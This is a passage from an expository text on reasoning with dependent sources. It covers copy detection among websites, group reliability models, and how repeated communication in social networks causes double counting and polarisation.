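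Real data can leave the same doubt. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers separately judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model, which assumes that the readers' errors were independent, estimates that readers 1 and 3 each missed about a quarter of true cases and raised false alarms on about 1% of the other men, while reader 2 missed 36% and raised false alarms on 3.5%. Reader 2 may have been less accurate or have used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors by readers 1 and 3 would also fit the results. The data can't test independence because the model uses all seven frequencies to estimate its seven unknowns.

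A fourth source lets the listener test whether the sources are independent. Suppose the good source is A, the copies are X and Y, and the fourth is an independent source B with r = 0.7. If all four were independent, m(A,B) × m(X,Y), m(A,X) × m(B,Y) and m(A,Y) × m(B,X) would be equal, since each would be the product of all four values of 2r − 1. The products are actually 0.24, 0.0096 and 0.0096, so some of the sources must be dependent.

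The test does not show which sources are dependent. The record fits the true explanation, that X and Y are copies, but it fits equally well if X and Y are both perfect and A and B are poor sources (r = 0.56 and 0.54) that share many errors. Further independent sources make the second explanation less plausible, because all of them would have to share errors with A and B, but they never rule it out.

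Parisi and colleagues studied a similar problem with a "cartel", a group of sources that aims at its own target instead of the truth. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the researchers' method gives the cartel no weight in a long enough record, provided that the sum of (2π − 1)² is larger for the honest sources than for the cartel. Here π is an honest source's accuracy about the truth, or a cartel member's accuracy in hitting the target. An honest source that is right 80% of the time adds 0.36 to its side's sum, and a cartel member who always hits the target adds 1, so three such members can outweigh eight such honest sources but not nine. In simulations, the method resisted cartels much better than majority voting did, though every method failed once the cartel was large enough.

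### Coherence as evidence of reliability

Epistemologists have also asked whether coherent testimony, meaning statements that fit together well, is evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Earlier work had tried to connect coherence directly with truth, but impossibility results by Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) strongly suggest that no non-trivial measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, other things being equal. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), Olsson and Schubert proposed looking for measures on which greater coherence always makes the sources more likely to be reliable. In the simplest case, several existing measures failed this test, but Shogenji's measure passed.

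Shogenji's measure is the probability that two statements are both true, divided by what that probability would be if they were unrelated:

S = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Suppose each witness has a probability p of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise speaks at random, making each statement as often as it is true. If the witnesses are independent, the probability that a given one is reliable after both have spoken is

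(p²S + p(1 − p)) / (p²S + 1 − p²),

which rises with S. For p = 0.6, it stays at 0.6 if the statements are unrelated and falls to 0.375 if they contradict each other. If both witnesses predict a storm, it rises to 0.71 where storms come every other day, and to 0.91 where they come one day in ten. Agreement on something improbable is stronger evidence because randomisers would seldom produce it.

This calculation requires the same two assumptions as the three-source formula. The first is that neither witness is anti-reliable, because anti-reliable witnesses would agree with each other just as often as reliable ones. The second is that neither witness copies the other. If the second witness always repeats the first, their agreement is certain in advance, so it is no evidence that either is reliable. Surprising agreement therefore supports both reliability and copying, so the listener needs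 some way to tell them apart.

### Detecting copies from shared errors

When two pupils hand in similar answers to a multiple-choice quiz, their teacher may wonder whether one copied. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, because two good pupils will share many right answers without copying but are unlikely to choose the same wrong ones. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, apply this reasoning to websites that copy from each other without saying so.

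Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the idea into a Bayesian calculation. Each question has one true answer and n false ones. An independent source is wrong with probability ε, and is then equally likely to give any of the false answers. A copier takes each answer from the other source with probability c and otherwise answers independently. For each question that two sources both answer, the odds that one copies the other are multiplied by

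- c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c if they give the same true answer
- cn/ε + 1 − c if they give the same false answer
- 1 − c if they give different answers.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on online bookshops' lists of authors, with ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 and a prior probability of 0.2 that any two shops are dependent. With these values, a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, a shared false answer multiplies them by 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5. Suppose two shops list the same ten books, agreeing on eight and disagreeing on two. The odds are about 23 to 1 against copying if all eight shared answers are true, but about 14 to 1 in favour if one of them is false.

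Shared errors are very informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so n = 1 and a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by just 4.2. The method is therefore much better suited to names, dates and addresses than to verdicts.

The listener needs to know which answers are true to detect copying, but also needs to detect copying to work out which answers are true. Dong and colleagues' algorithm handles this by going back and forth:

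1. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources, allowing for uncertainty about which answers are true.
2. Count the votes for each answer, reducing a source's vote by the probability that it copied the answer from a source already counted.
3. Take the answer with the most votes as true for each question.
4. Re-estimate the probabilities of copying, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

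For example, suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 0.4 probability of being dependent, and c = 0.8. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or about 0.46. This shortcut gives a total of 2.14 votes, close to the 2.08 found by going through every possible pattern of copying.

In one worked example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all five, source 2 about three, and source 3 about two. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3 with a few changes. A simple vote gets three employers wrong because the copies outvote source 1. An algorithm that estimates dependence between sources at first gives sources 1 and 2 a 0.87 probability of being dependent, because they share three answers. Once it provisionally accepts those answers as true, that probability falls to 0.18, while the probabilities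 for sources 3, 4 and 5 stay high. The algorithm then gets four of the five employers right.

Weighting sources by accuracy corrects the last one. The weight is log(nA/(1 − A)), where A is the source's estimated accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. This equals the log-odds weight plus log n, because agreement is stronger evidence when there are many wrong answers. Without copy detection, however, these weights would make the result worse in this example, since the copied sources would look the most accurate.

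### Results on real data

The bookshop data came from the website AbeBooks and covered 877 shops, 1,263 computer science books and 24,364 listings. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Books with the right list of authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy, without copy detection | 79 |
| Copy detection, without weighting by accuracy | 83 |
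| Both | 87 |
| Both, treating similar lists as partial support for each other | 89 |

Copy detection helped more than any other single change. Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the algorithm judged 508 to be probably dependent. Checking against the book covers showed that the method improved the author lists, but it couldn't confirm that these shops had copied.

A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is common. The simple vote's most frequent error, on 23 of the 100 books, was to leave out an author, and two shops could easily do this independently. If half of all mistakes about a book take the same form, sharing that mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 8, not 400. Dong and colleagues extend their method to handle uneven errors, but the extension requires some idea of which mistakes are common. Shared errors also don't show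 how two sources are connected. Shops that both used a publisher's faulty catalogue would look much like shops that copied from each other.

Berti-Equille and colleagues describe other cases in which similarity is misleading. Science fiction fans may give the *Star Wars* films similar ratings because they have similar tastes, and there is no true rating that would expose shared errors. A slow independent source may look like a copier because it always publishes after the others. Dependence can also produce disagreement, as when one film reviewer always gives the opposite of another's rating.

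Copiers can also try to avoid detection. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 sources alongside falsifiers who all gave the same false answer to one question. When the falsifiers copied all their other answers from one another, even 1,000 of them could not get the false answer accepted. When they chose half of their other answers at random, six were enough. Four were enough if they mostly copied from a falsifier who was right about everything else.

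### Reliability by group

The method compares sources two at a time, which becomes awkward when many sources draw on one origin. In *Mining Collective Intelligence in Diverse Groups*, Qi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2013) instead sort sources into groups and estimate each group's reliability. They argue that judging sources individually can overrate a source when many dependent sources repeat its mistakes.

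In their model, the members of a group share the same probabilities of giving each answer to a given question. Each group has a general reliability, but may be unreliable on particular questions. On those questions, its members' answers may be uninformative or may tend to be false. If they tend to be false, the model treats a member's answer as evidence against that answer. The number of groups is not fixed in advance. The prior probability that two sources belong to the same group is 1/(1 + κ), where κ is a parameter of the model.

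On the AbeBooks data, the model found 33 groups of shops and gave the right authors for 95 of the 100 books. Accuracy was highest at κ = 5, which corresponds to a one-in-six prior chance that two shops belong to the same group, and was much lower when the model put all the shops in one group. The model also did best on 36,280 Flickr photographs, which 13,528 users had tagged with words such as "cat" or "waterfall". About 92% of the tags it accepted were right, compared with 87% for Dong and colleagues' method and 85% for simple voting.

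A group still counts for more than a single vote. In one example by Qi and colleagues, 20 members of a group say that an answer is 0, and with the chosen settings it takes about 15 independent sources saying 1 to outweigh them. This discount would be far too small for exact copies, which together amount to one source, but it could be right for people who influence each other and still use their own judgement.

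### What reports alone cannot settle

Bara proved that no rule can always distinguish copying from independent agreement from the reports alone. Suppose two sources with reliability r = 0.7 both say "yes" to a question with even prior odds. The probability of "yes" is 0.7 if one copied the other and 0.845 if they are independent. A listener who knows the sources' exact reliability but sees only their reports must assign the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 0.072 in at least one of them.

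The theorem concerns one pair of reports on one question, so it is consistent with the results on bookshops. Over many questions, independent sources with r = 0.7 would agree 58% of the time and exact copies would always agree, so a listener who knew the sources' reliability could soon tell whether they were copies. If the listener doesn't know their reliability, two sources that always agree could be copies of any reliability or independent sources that are always right.

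Copy detection therefore depends on further assumptions. Dong and colleagues assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, a weaker form of the presumption that sources do better than chance. They also assume that independent errors are spread over many false answers, and that a copier behaves similarly from one question to the next. In practice, there must also be enough independent sources to identify the truth. When Dong and colleagues simulated ten independent sources that were wrong 90% of the time, together with nine copiers of one of them, their method gradually came to favor the copied answers. With more independent sources, the problem disappeared.

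Similar wording is not a safe substitute for a record of shared errors. Bara had a language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos, then tested a program that grouped the resulting reports by the similarity of their explanations. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary, with the estimates unchanged, raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while using four separate memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04. The rewriting was artificial, but it shows that such a program can count one origin as several.

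Failing to notice that reports share an origin leads to the overconfidence that Bara found when treating repeated readings of one document as independent. With sixteen reports from one memo, nominal 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 40% of the time. With sixteen reports that each came from a different memo, the intervals contained it 93% of the time, so the number of reports did not cause the overconfidence.

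The most direct remedy is to record where each report came from. This shows which reports share a source, but not how strongly their errors are correlated. Reports with different recorded origins may also share an unrecorded one. If listeners give more weight to independent sources, copiers have a reason to hide their sources.

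## Unmodelled dependence in social networks

When people talk to each other regularly, their opinions become dependent. Alex tells Jessie about a forecast, Jessie tells Sam, and when Sam mentions it to Alex, Alex may take it as new support. Few people keep track of such routes, so the natural shortcut is to treat each neighbour (each person they hear from directly) as an independent source. This can be harmless the first time people share information, but it causes errors when they share it again.

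### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of a group whose members keep comparing estimates of some quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own current estimate and their neighbours'. The weights never change. If everyone gives some weight to their own estimate, and information can travel from any member to any other, all the estimates settle on a single value. This value is a weighted average of the original estimates, and a member's weight in it is their influence. It satisfies

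influence of A = the sum, over all members, of (the member's influence × the weight that member gives A),

so people gain influence when influential people listen to them.

If all links run both ways, and members give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours plus one. In a star network, one person, the hub, talks to nine others who talk only to the hub. The hub scores 10 and the others score 2 each, for a total of 28. The hub's original estimate therefore gets 10/28, or 36%, of the weight in the final opinion, and each of the others gets 7%. If the ten estimates were independent and equally accurate, each should get 10%.

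The error enters in the second round. After the first round, the hub holds the plain average of all ten estimates, which is the best estimate anyone could make. Each of the nine neighbours now holds an average of their own estimate and the hub's. When the hub averages again, half of what the neighbours report is the hub's original estimate. That estimate's weight in the hub's opinion rises from 10% to 46%, before settling at 36%.

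DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, called people's failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias and based their account of influence on it. Because of this bias, a person's influence depends on their position in the network as well as their accuracy. They also showed that if people discuss many issues with the same neighbours, their remaining disagreements eventually line up along a single dimension, like left and right. This happens because averaging makes some patterns of disagreement fade faster than others, and the slowest pattern to fade is the same for every issue.

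If the original estimates are independent and equally accurate, the star's final opinion has the same error variance as an average of 5.8 such estimates. The group therefore has an effective number of sources of 5.8, about four fewer than its number of members. Golub and Jackson (2010) showed in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, when the original estimates are independent and correct on average, the final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. A star doesn't meet this condition, because the hub's influence falls only to one third as the group grows. However large the star, its final opinion is never more accurate than an average of nine independent estimates.

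A ring network meets the condition, and so does a network in which everyone talks to everyone, because all members have equal influence in both. The condition therefore depends on how evenly people listen to one another, not on the number of links. It also assumes that the original estimates are independent. If everyone began from the same misleading forecast, no pattern of links would remove its error.

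### Repeated multiplication

Averaging always leaves the group's opinion somewhere between those of its most extreme members, but multiplying odds can push it beyond them. Suppose Alex's evidence favours a storm by 4 to 1 and Jessie's separate evidence favours a calm day by 2 to 1. They tell each other their odds, multiply, and both correctly reach 2 to 1 for a storm. If they keep comparing notes, and each treats the other's updated opinion as new evidence, they reach 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, even though neither has gathered any more evidence.

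In larger groups, repetition also distorts the balance of the evidence. Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives*, illustrates this with a version of pass-the-parcel. Ten simulated agents each start with one parcel of information, and in every round each agent passes copies of everything it holds to its neighbours. If the agents are arranged in a ring, a simpler network than Hahn's, each holds nine parcels after two rounds, three of which are copies of its own. After ten rounds each holds 59,049 parcels, including 8,955 copies of its own and only 2,904 of the one that started on the opposite side of the ring.

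Hahn points out that different parts of a network can then draw different conclusions. Suppose four agents in a row start with evidence for a claim and the other six with equally strong evidence against it, so that the ten parcels together count mildly against the claim. After ten rounds, the two agents in the middle of the four hold 32,495 copies in favour and 26,554 against, while the other eight agents hold more copies against than in favour. If the agents counted every copy as new evidence, they would all be practically certain by now, but the middle two would be certain of the wrong answer. The group would be split even though no agent distrusts another. The middle two agents' copies do not favour the right answer until the thirteenth round.

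### Olsson's simulation

Real conversations are less regular than this, since people talk on and off, meet new evidence and keep quiet when unsure. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere built a simulation called Laputa to study such groups. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson 2017) describes it. Every agent wants to know whether one claim is true. At each step, an agent has some chance of getting a result from its own inquiries, which is right with a fixed probability. It may also hear from its neighbours. Each link has a communication chance and a threshold: the speaker asserts the claim only if its degree of belief is above, say, 0.8, denies it only if that degree is below 0.2, and otherwise stays silent. Speakers never state their degree of belief, because Angere and Olsson doubt that people can find out their own by introspection.

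Listeners use Olsson's equations for expectation-based updating to revise their belief and their trust in the speaker. Olsson (2015, *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology*) explains that the program can generate thousands of random networks that share some feature, such as a certain level of trust, and measure how much closer their members come to the truth on average.

The agents treat every message as independent of all the others, even when the same speaker repeats it. In Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), the threshold for speaking was 0.8, and some agents had a fixed trust of 0.66, so each "yes" multiplied their odds by 1.94. Such an agent, starting at even odds and hearing nobody else, needs three more "yes" than "no" results before it will speak. If the results really have r = 0.66, its first "yes" is worth at least 7 to 1, but a neighbour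 with the same fixed trust multiplies its odds by only 1.94. After hearing it four times, the neighbour has multiplied its odds by 14, which is too much if the speaker has learned nothing more. An agent with a firm opinion repeated it about once every four steps, whereas each agent received new evidence only once every ten.

Communication in this simulation conveys real information but also exaggerates it. Hahn compares three kinds of agents in sample runs: agents who communicate, "shadow" agents who receive the same evidence but never communicate, and an ideal agent who receives everyone's evidence directly and weights it correctly. The communicating agents are usually closer to the ideal agent than the shadow agents are, but less confident than the ideal agent because each has only part of the group's evidence. Occasionally, the communicating agents' average belief becomes more extreme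 than all the evidence in the network can justify.

Hahn uses this to explain an old finding in social psychology, that groups often hold more extreme views after a discussion than their members held before it. Sensible people who lean towards a claim probably do so because they have more evidence for it than against it, so any new evidence they hear in discussion will usually point the same way. That part of the shift is justified, but double counting then pushes the group further than its evidence warrants.

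### Connectivity and clustering

If repetition is the problem, networks with more routes between people should be worse at finding the truth. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, tested this with Olsson's simulation. Their agents began undecided, could consult outside sources and then deliberated in a wide range of networks, and the researchers measured how likely each network was to converge on the truth. They attributed 96% of the variation between networks to the average number of neighbours and the amount of clustering. Clustering is how often a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. More of either feature made a network less likely to converge on the truth and made some or all of its members more likely to lock into a false opinion.

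Clustering matters because it creates short loops. If Jessie and Sam both talk to Alex and to each other, what Alex tells Jessie can return to Alex through Sam two steps later. The 96% figure measures how well the two features explain differences between networks, not how large those differences are, so it doesn't mean that a well-connected group is nearly always wrong.

Hahn adds that structure affects accuracy even among networks with the same number of members and links. Two people with equally good evidence, the same number of neighbours and the same amount of information from them can still differ in accuracy because of their positions in the network. Discussion can also make members more accurate on average without changing the accuracy of the group's average opinion. If error is the squared distance from the truth, the error of the average opinion equals the members' average error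 minus the variance of their opinions. Discussion that pulls opinions together without moving their average therefore reduces the members' average error and the variance by the same amount.

Angere and Olsson also found that extra links usually harmed their groups. They then changed the rules so that agents could communicate only what they were almost certain of, and could not repeat themselves without new supporting evidence. Under these rules, extra links could make the group more accurate, although there was a trade-off between accuracy and polarisation. This is good evidence that the harm comes largely from repeated and low-quality messages rather than from the links themselves.

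### When neighbours stop trusting each other

In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013), agents who already leaned the same way became more extreme and came to trust each other more as they deliberated. Their growing trust made each further message more persuasive, so the process reinforced itself.

The same equations can drive the opinions of people who disagree further apart. One example is the earlier stepwise listener with trust density 2r, who is 95% sure of a claim that a neighbour keeps denying.

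| Denials heard | Belief in the claim | Expected trust in the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 90.5% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 89.6% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 95.1% | lower still |

As before, a denial raises the listener's belief in the claim once expected trust is below one half, and after four denials the listener is slightly surer of the claim than at the start. With trust fixed at 2/3, the same four denials would have lowered the listener's belief to 54%. The beliefs of a neighbour who starts at 5% and hears four assertions change symmetrically, leaving the neighbour slightly surer that the claim is false, so the two end up further apart than before they spoke.

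O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, studied distrust in a model with no double counting. Their agents are like doctors choosing between an established treatment, known to succeed half the time, and a new one that is slightly better but that, for all they know, could be slightly worse. Each agent uses whichever treatment it thinks is better and shares its raw results with everyone. Agents hear each result only once, directly from whoever collected it.

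Trust depends on how far apart two agents' beliefs are. Let E be a result that Ian reports to Jill, and H the hypothesis that the new treatment is better. Jill updates by Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × c + P(H | not E) × (1 − c),

where c is her confidence that Ian really observed E. If Ian agrees with her exactly, c = 1. As the distance d between their beliefs grows, c falls, at a speed that depends on a multiplier m. When d × m reaches 1, c is simply the probability Jill gave E before Ian spoke, and his report has no effect on her.

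Suppose Jill's belief in H is 0.5, m = 3, and E has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if not. If she fully trusted Ian's report of E, her belief in H would rise to 0.6. If Ian's own belief in H is 0.67, his report raises hers only to 0.55, and if his is 0.83, hers doesn't change. If Ian is almost certain of H, Jill either still ignores him or lowers her belief to 0.45, depending on which of two rules she follows. O'Connor and Weatherall call the second rule anti-updating. It resembles the behaviour of Olsson's agents once their expected trust is below one half.

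O'Connor and Weatherall ran groups of 2 to 20 agents 1,000 times at each combination of settings. Without distrust, every group reached a consensus, usually the true one. When agents could ignore those they disagreed with, 40% of all runs ended in true consensus, 10% in false consensus and 50% in lasting division. These shares depend on the settings, and a single permanent dissenter was enough for a run to count as divided. Division lasts because sceptics don't test the new treatment themselves and, once their beliefs are far enough from those of the agents who do, they ignore those agents' evidence.

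Milder distrust, with m = 1, produced no permanent division, though consensus took two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) confirms the delay in variations on the model and finds that a network's shape matters even when the amount of connection is the same. O'Connor and Weatherall see a real case in the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects the first of serving insurers.

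### Separating distrust from double counting

Zollman (2025) points out that modellers can switch off a bias in their agents, which experimenters can't do with people. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow did this with Olsson's simulation, in groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents over 50 steps. Some agents updated their trust and others kept it fixed at 0.66. Each communicating agent had a shadow agent that received the same evidence but heard from nobody. A group counted as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure it was false.

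| Agents | Do messages repeat old information? | Can agents lose trust? | Lasting division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, fixed trust | no | no | none |
| Silent, updating trust | no | yes | some |
| Communicating, fixed trust | yes | no | more than among their silent shadows |
| Communicating, updating trust | yes | yes | can exceed the two separate effects combined |
| O'Connor and Weatherall's, without distrust | no | no | none |
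| O'Connor and Weatherall's, all settings | no | yes | half of runs |

Either mechanism can therefore divide a group by itself. In Olsson's simulation, communication had a much larger effect than the other mechanism, and their combined effect grew worse in larger networks. The three researchers conclude that polarisation can arise even when agents cannot distrust their neighbours. When trust was fixed, clustering seemed to help maintain minority views, since agents with like-minded neighbours keep hearing support for their opinions.

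The zero in the first row is less informative than it looks, because silent agents with fixed trust had almost no chance of becoming extreme, whatever the evidence. Such an agent needs eleven more results on one side than on the other to pass the 99.9% cut-off, and it received only about five results in the whole run. An updating agent could pass the cut-off with seven results that all agreed. But the researchers also measured the widest gap between agents' beliefs, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, and found the same pattern.

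In these runs, communication made agents more accurate when the evidence entering the network was good and less accurate when that evidence was poor. Updating trust rather than keeping it fixed made surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

### Agreement on one subject and trust on another

So far the groups have discussed one question, whereas *The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* (Jansson and Hattiangadi, 2025) models people who exchange beliefs on several unrelated topics. It compares content filtering, where people reject a message if it conflicts with what they already believe, with source filtering, where they accept or reject a message according to who sent it.

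Source filtering often produces two large camps with opposite views on almost everything, even when the topics have no logical connection. If Ana and Ben agree about the climate, Ana is more willing to accept Ben's view of vaccines, which gives them more in common and makes her more willing to accept his view of taxes. In *Polarization*, Stockholm University's account of the study, Jansson says that for such camps to form, it is enough that people mostly trust those who already think roughly as they do. Recommendation systems that suggest what similar users liked work in much the same way.

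DeMarzo and colleagues derived a similar one-dimensional pattern without assuming any distrust, so correlated opinions in a population aren't enough to identify the mechanism that produced them. Filtering sources can also be reasonable. A listener who can't assess vaccines has to rely on someone, and agreement on another topic is some evidence of good judgement if the two people formed their views separately. But after a few rounds of exchange, Ana and Ben agree largely because they have been listening to each other, so Ana is counting her own opinions as evidence of Ben's reliability.

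### Whether an ideal reasoner could do better

According to Olsson's *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, a number of studies have concluded that polarisation may be rational, because even ideal Bayesian agents can end up divided on the same evidence. His own simulation only weakly supports that conclusion, since its agents are not ideal. As Hahn notes, they wrongly assume that all their evidence is independent. Hahn's defence that nobody could do better in practice is separate from the claim that ideal agents can polarise.

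In the star, correcting for the network is easy. After the first round, the hub should ignore the others, because their new opinions contain nothing it hasn't already heard, and the others should adopt the hub's average as their own. Everyone then has the best possible estimate after two rounds. This works because everyone knows who talks to whom, when they talk and how they form their opinions.

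Pilditch and colleagues describe several obstacles to doing this in general. People seldom know the network beyond their own neighbours, so they can't draw the right diagram. Conversations also run in both directions, but the arrows of a Bayesian network can't form loops. The second difficulty looks manageable if "Alex's opinion on Monday" and "Alex's opinion on Wednesday" are separate nodes, because the arrows then run only forward in time. However, this makes the diagram much larger.

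Size is a serious obstacle even for someone who knows the whole network. Rahimian, Jadbabaie and Mossel studied this in 2017 for a group of ideal agents who each receive one private piece of evidence and then keep exchanging beliefs. In principle, an agent can list every combination of evidence the others might have received and rule out those that don't fit what they have said. With yes-or-no evidence, 20 people have about a million possible combinations, and 300 people have more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pilditch and colleagues report that Rahimian, Jadbabaie and Mossel proved the problem to be NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast general method is known.

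NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it allows for simple networks such as the star, and it does not rule out good approximations. Still, it is unreasonable to expect exact correction from people in large, complex networks. *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network* (2016) calls full rationality intractable in practice, which is why so much research uses simpler rules based on DeGroot's.

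### The third person's report

Pilditch and colleagues think there is a deeper problem, which would remain even in a tiny network with a known structure, no loops and ample computing power. In the earlier example, Alex and Jessie each pass on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Their two storm predictions justify 82% confidence in a storm if they heard separate forecasts and 76% if they heard the same one. If the listener instead hears only from Danny, who has talked to both friends, it should intuitively still matter whether the friends heard the same forecast.

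To include Danny in the diagram, the listener needs a table of how likely Danny is to predict a storm after each combination of the friends' reports. Pilditch and colleagues use 70% if both friends predict a storm, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. The listener's probability is then the same whether or not the friends shared a forecast. Pilditch and colleagues argue that it could differ only if the listener used different numbers for Danny in the two diagrams, but then the listener would have to supply the discount for dependence that the model was supposed to calculate.

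The equality is real, but it is a special feature of this table. Danny's chance of predicting a storm rises by 20 percentage points for each friend who predicts one. It is exactly as if Danny picked one friend at random and passed on that friend's view with a 30% chance of getting it wrong. Such a report only ever carries one friend's opinion, so how the two friends are related can't matter. Other reporting habits give different results, with the same table for Danny in both diagrams:

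| When Danny predicts a storm | Listener's probability if the forecasts were separate | If the friends heard the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 57% | 57% |
| When one friend, picked at random, does | 68% | 68% |
| Only when both friends do | 82% | 76% |
| When at least one friend does | 62.5% | 63.6% |

In the third row, the model produces the full discount without any adjustment by hand. In the last row, dependence counterintuitively makes Danny's report slightly stronger evidence. When the friends share a forecast, their mistakes tend to fall on the same days, so there are fewer calm days on which at least one of them wrongly predicts a storm.

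Pilditch and colleagues have a second argument, which still holds after the table is changed. The table describes what Danny does, and the model can't show what Danny ought to do. To work that out, the listener would have to treat Danny both as a node in the diagram and as an observer of it. They add that a table built this way would describe a hypothetical, well-behaved Danny instead of the real one.

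Calculating in two stages avoids the double role. The listener first works out what Danny would believe after each combination of reports, then uses a rule for when Danny speaks to turn these beliefs into the table. Suppose Danny predicts a storm only when more than 80% sure. If Danny knows how the friends got their information, two storm predictions make Danny 82% sure when the friends heard separate forecasts, so Danny speaks, but only 76% sure when they heard the same one, so Danny stays silent. A listener who knows this about Danny can be 82% sure of a storm when Danny predicts one, without knowing what the friends heard. If Danny treats every friend as independent, Danny speaks in both cases and the listener has to make the correction. The listener's probability of a storm should then be 82% for separate forecasts, 76% for a shared one, or 79% if the two are equally likely.

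The Bayesian framework can represent third-party reports, but the listener must decide which kind of person Danny is, just as they had to supply the 80% accuracy for Alex and Jessie. The objection about a hypothetical Danny is best understood as a warning about this. The problem becomes more serious as chains grow longer, because the listener must then guess what Danny assumed about the friends, what they assumed about their own sources, and so on. A wrong guess early in the chain affects everything after it.

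### Practical remedies

Since exact correction is usually infeasible, it makes sense to change how people communicate, and the easiest change is to pass on where information came from. Hahn, like Pilditch and colleagues, gives the example of several people reporting a bear in the neighbourhood. The listener can tell that there was only one sighting if each person says that John saw the bear on Tuesday at 10 p.m., but not if each says only that someone saw a bear. Hahn expects such details to reduce double counting without eliminating it, because people also pass on overall judgements that already combine several sources.

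People can also apply this remedy by passing on only what is new to the listener. When Alex and Jessie meet again, neither has anything new to say, so they stay at the correct 2 to 1. In a network without loops, such as the star, speakers only need to leave out what they learned from the listener. In a ring, messages also need labels showing their origin, because Alex's information can come back from the other side through people who don't know it began with Alex. Angere and Olsson's rule against repeating oneself without new evidence is a rougher form of the same idea, but easier to follow.

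Groups can also collect everyone's opinion before discussion starts. In the star network, the average was perfect after one round, and further rounds made it worse. Collecting opinions first keeps them independent, but they leave out whatever people would have learned from each other's reasons. A group might therefore do better to record first opinions, then allow discussion, and keep both results.

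Pilditch and colleagues suggest that societies might consider a blunter remedy for online networks, limiting the number or density of connections. Simulations by Hahn, Hansen and Olsson support this. But a network with fewer links can weight estimates less accurately. In DeGroot's model, a group of ten in which everyone talks to everyone has 45 links and gives each estimate its correct weight, whereas the star has nine links and gives the hub's estimate 36% of the total weight. Removing links at random would not help if it left a few people at the centre.

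Other research on the benefits of sparse networks uses models like O'Connor and Weatherall's, but without the distrust. Angere and Olsson describe results by Kevin Zollman in which sparser networks were slower but more often right. This is because one run of bad luck in a dense network can persuade everyone at once to stop testing the better option, which is a separate problem from double counting. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reports that this benefit was not robust to changes in the models' settings. The case for fewer connections is therefore strongest where people mostly repeat opinions, and weak where they share fresh data.

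Once distrust has set in, better information may not help much either. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, model two groups whose members conform to their own side, reject the other side's views and listen to a possibly biased media outlet. In this model, information campaigns and censorship can make average opinion more accurate, but under some conditions they backfire. A campaign could backfire if it persuades one group, because people in the other group who define themselves against the first would have a new reason to reject the message.

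Prediction markets offer people money for noticing dependence. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, £1 if there is a storm, so the price acts as the group's probability of a storm. Suppose ten people have heard the same storm forecast, which is right 80% of the time, but treat each other's opinions as independent and push the price up to 99p. A trader who knows they all heard the same forecast can sell contracts for 99p that are worth 80p on average. These sales lower the price, and the surer the trader is, the more they can sell. Pilditch and colleagues cite some indication that markets are at least somewhat robust to dependence for this reason.

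This remedy works only if someone knows about the shared forecast and has enough money to move the price. If every trader makes the same mistake, the price will reflect it. Markets also need a question that will be settled, since a contract on who committed a murder can't pay out while the case is unsolved. They are better suited to tomorrow's weather or next year's election than to most disputes that divide people for decades.

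## How people handle dependent sources

Outside a market, listeners aren't paid for noticing that ten opinions come from one forecast. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people notice anyway, and how they respond. In most of these experiments, participants rate invented claims from invented sources. The results can show whether people change their minds in the right direction, but seldom whether they do so by the right amount.

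### Surprising claims and distrusted sources

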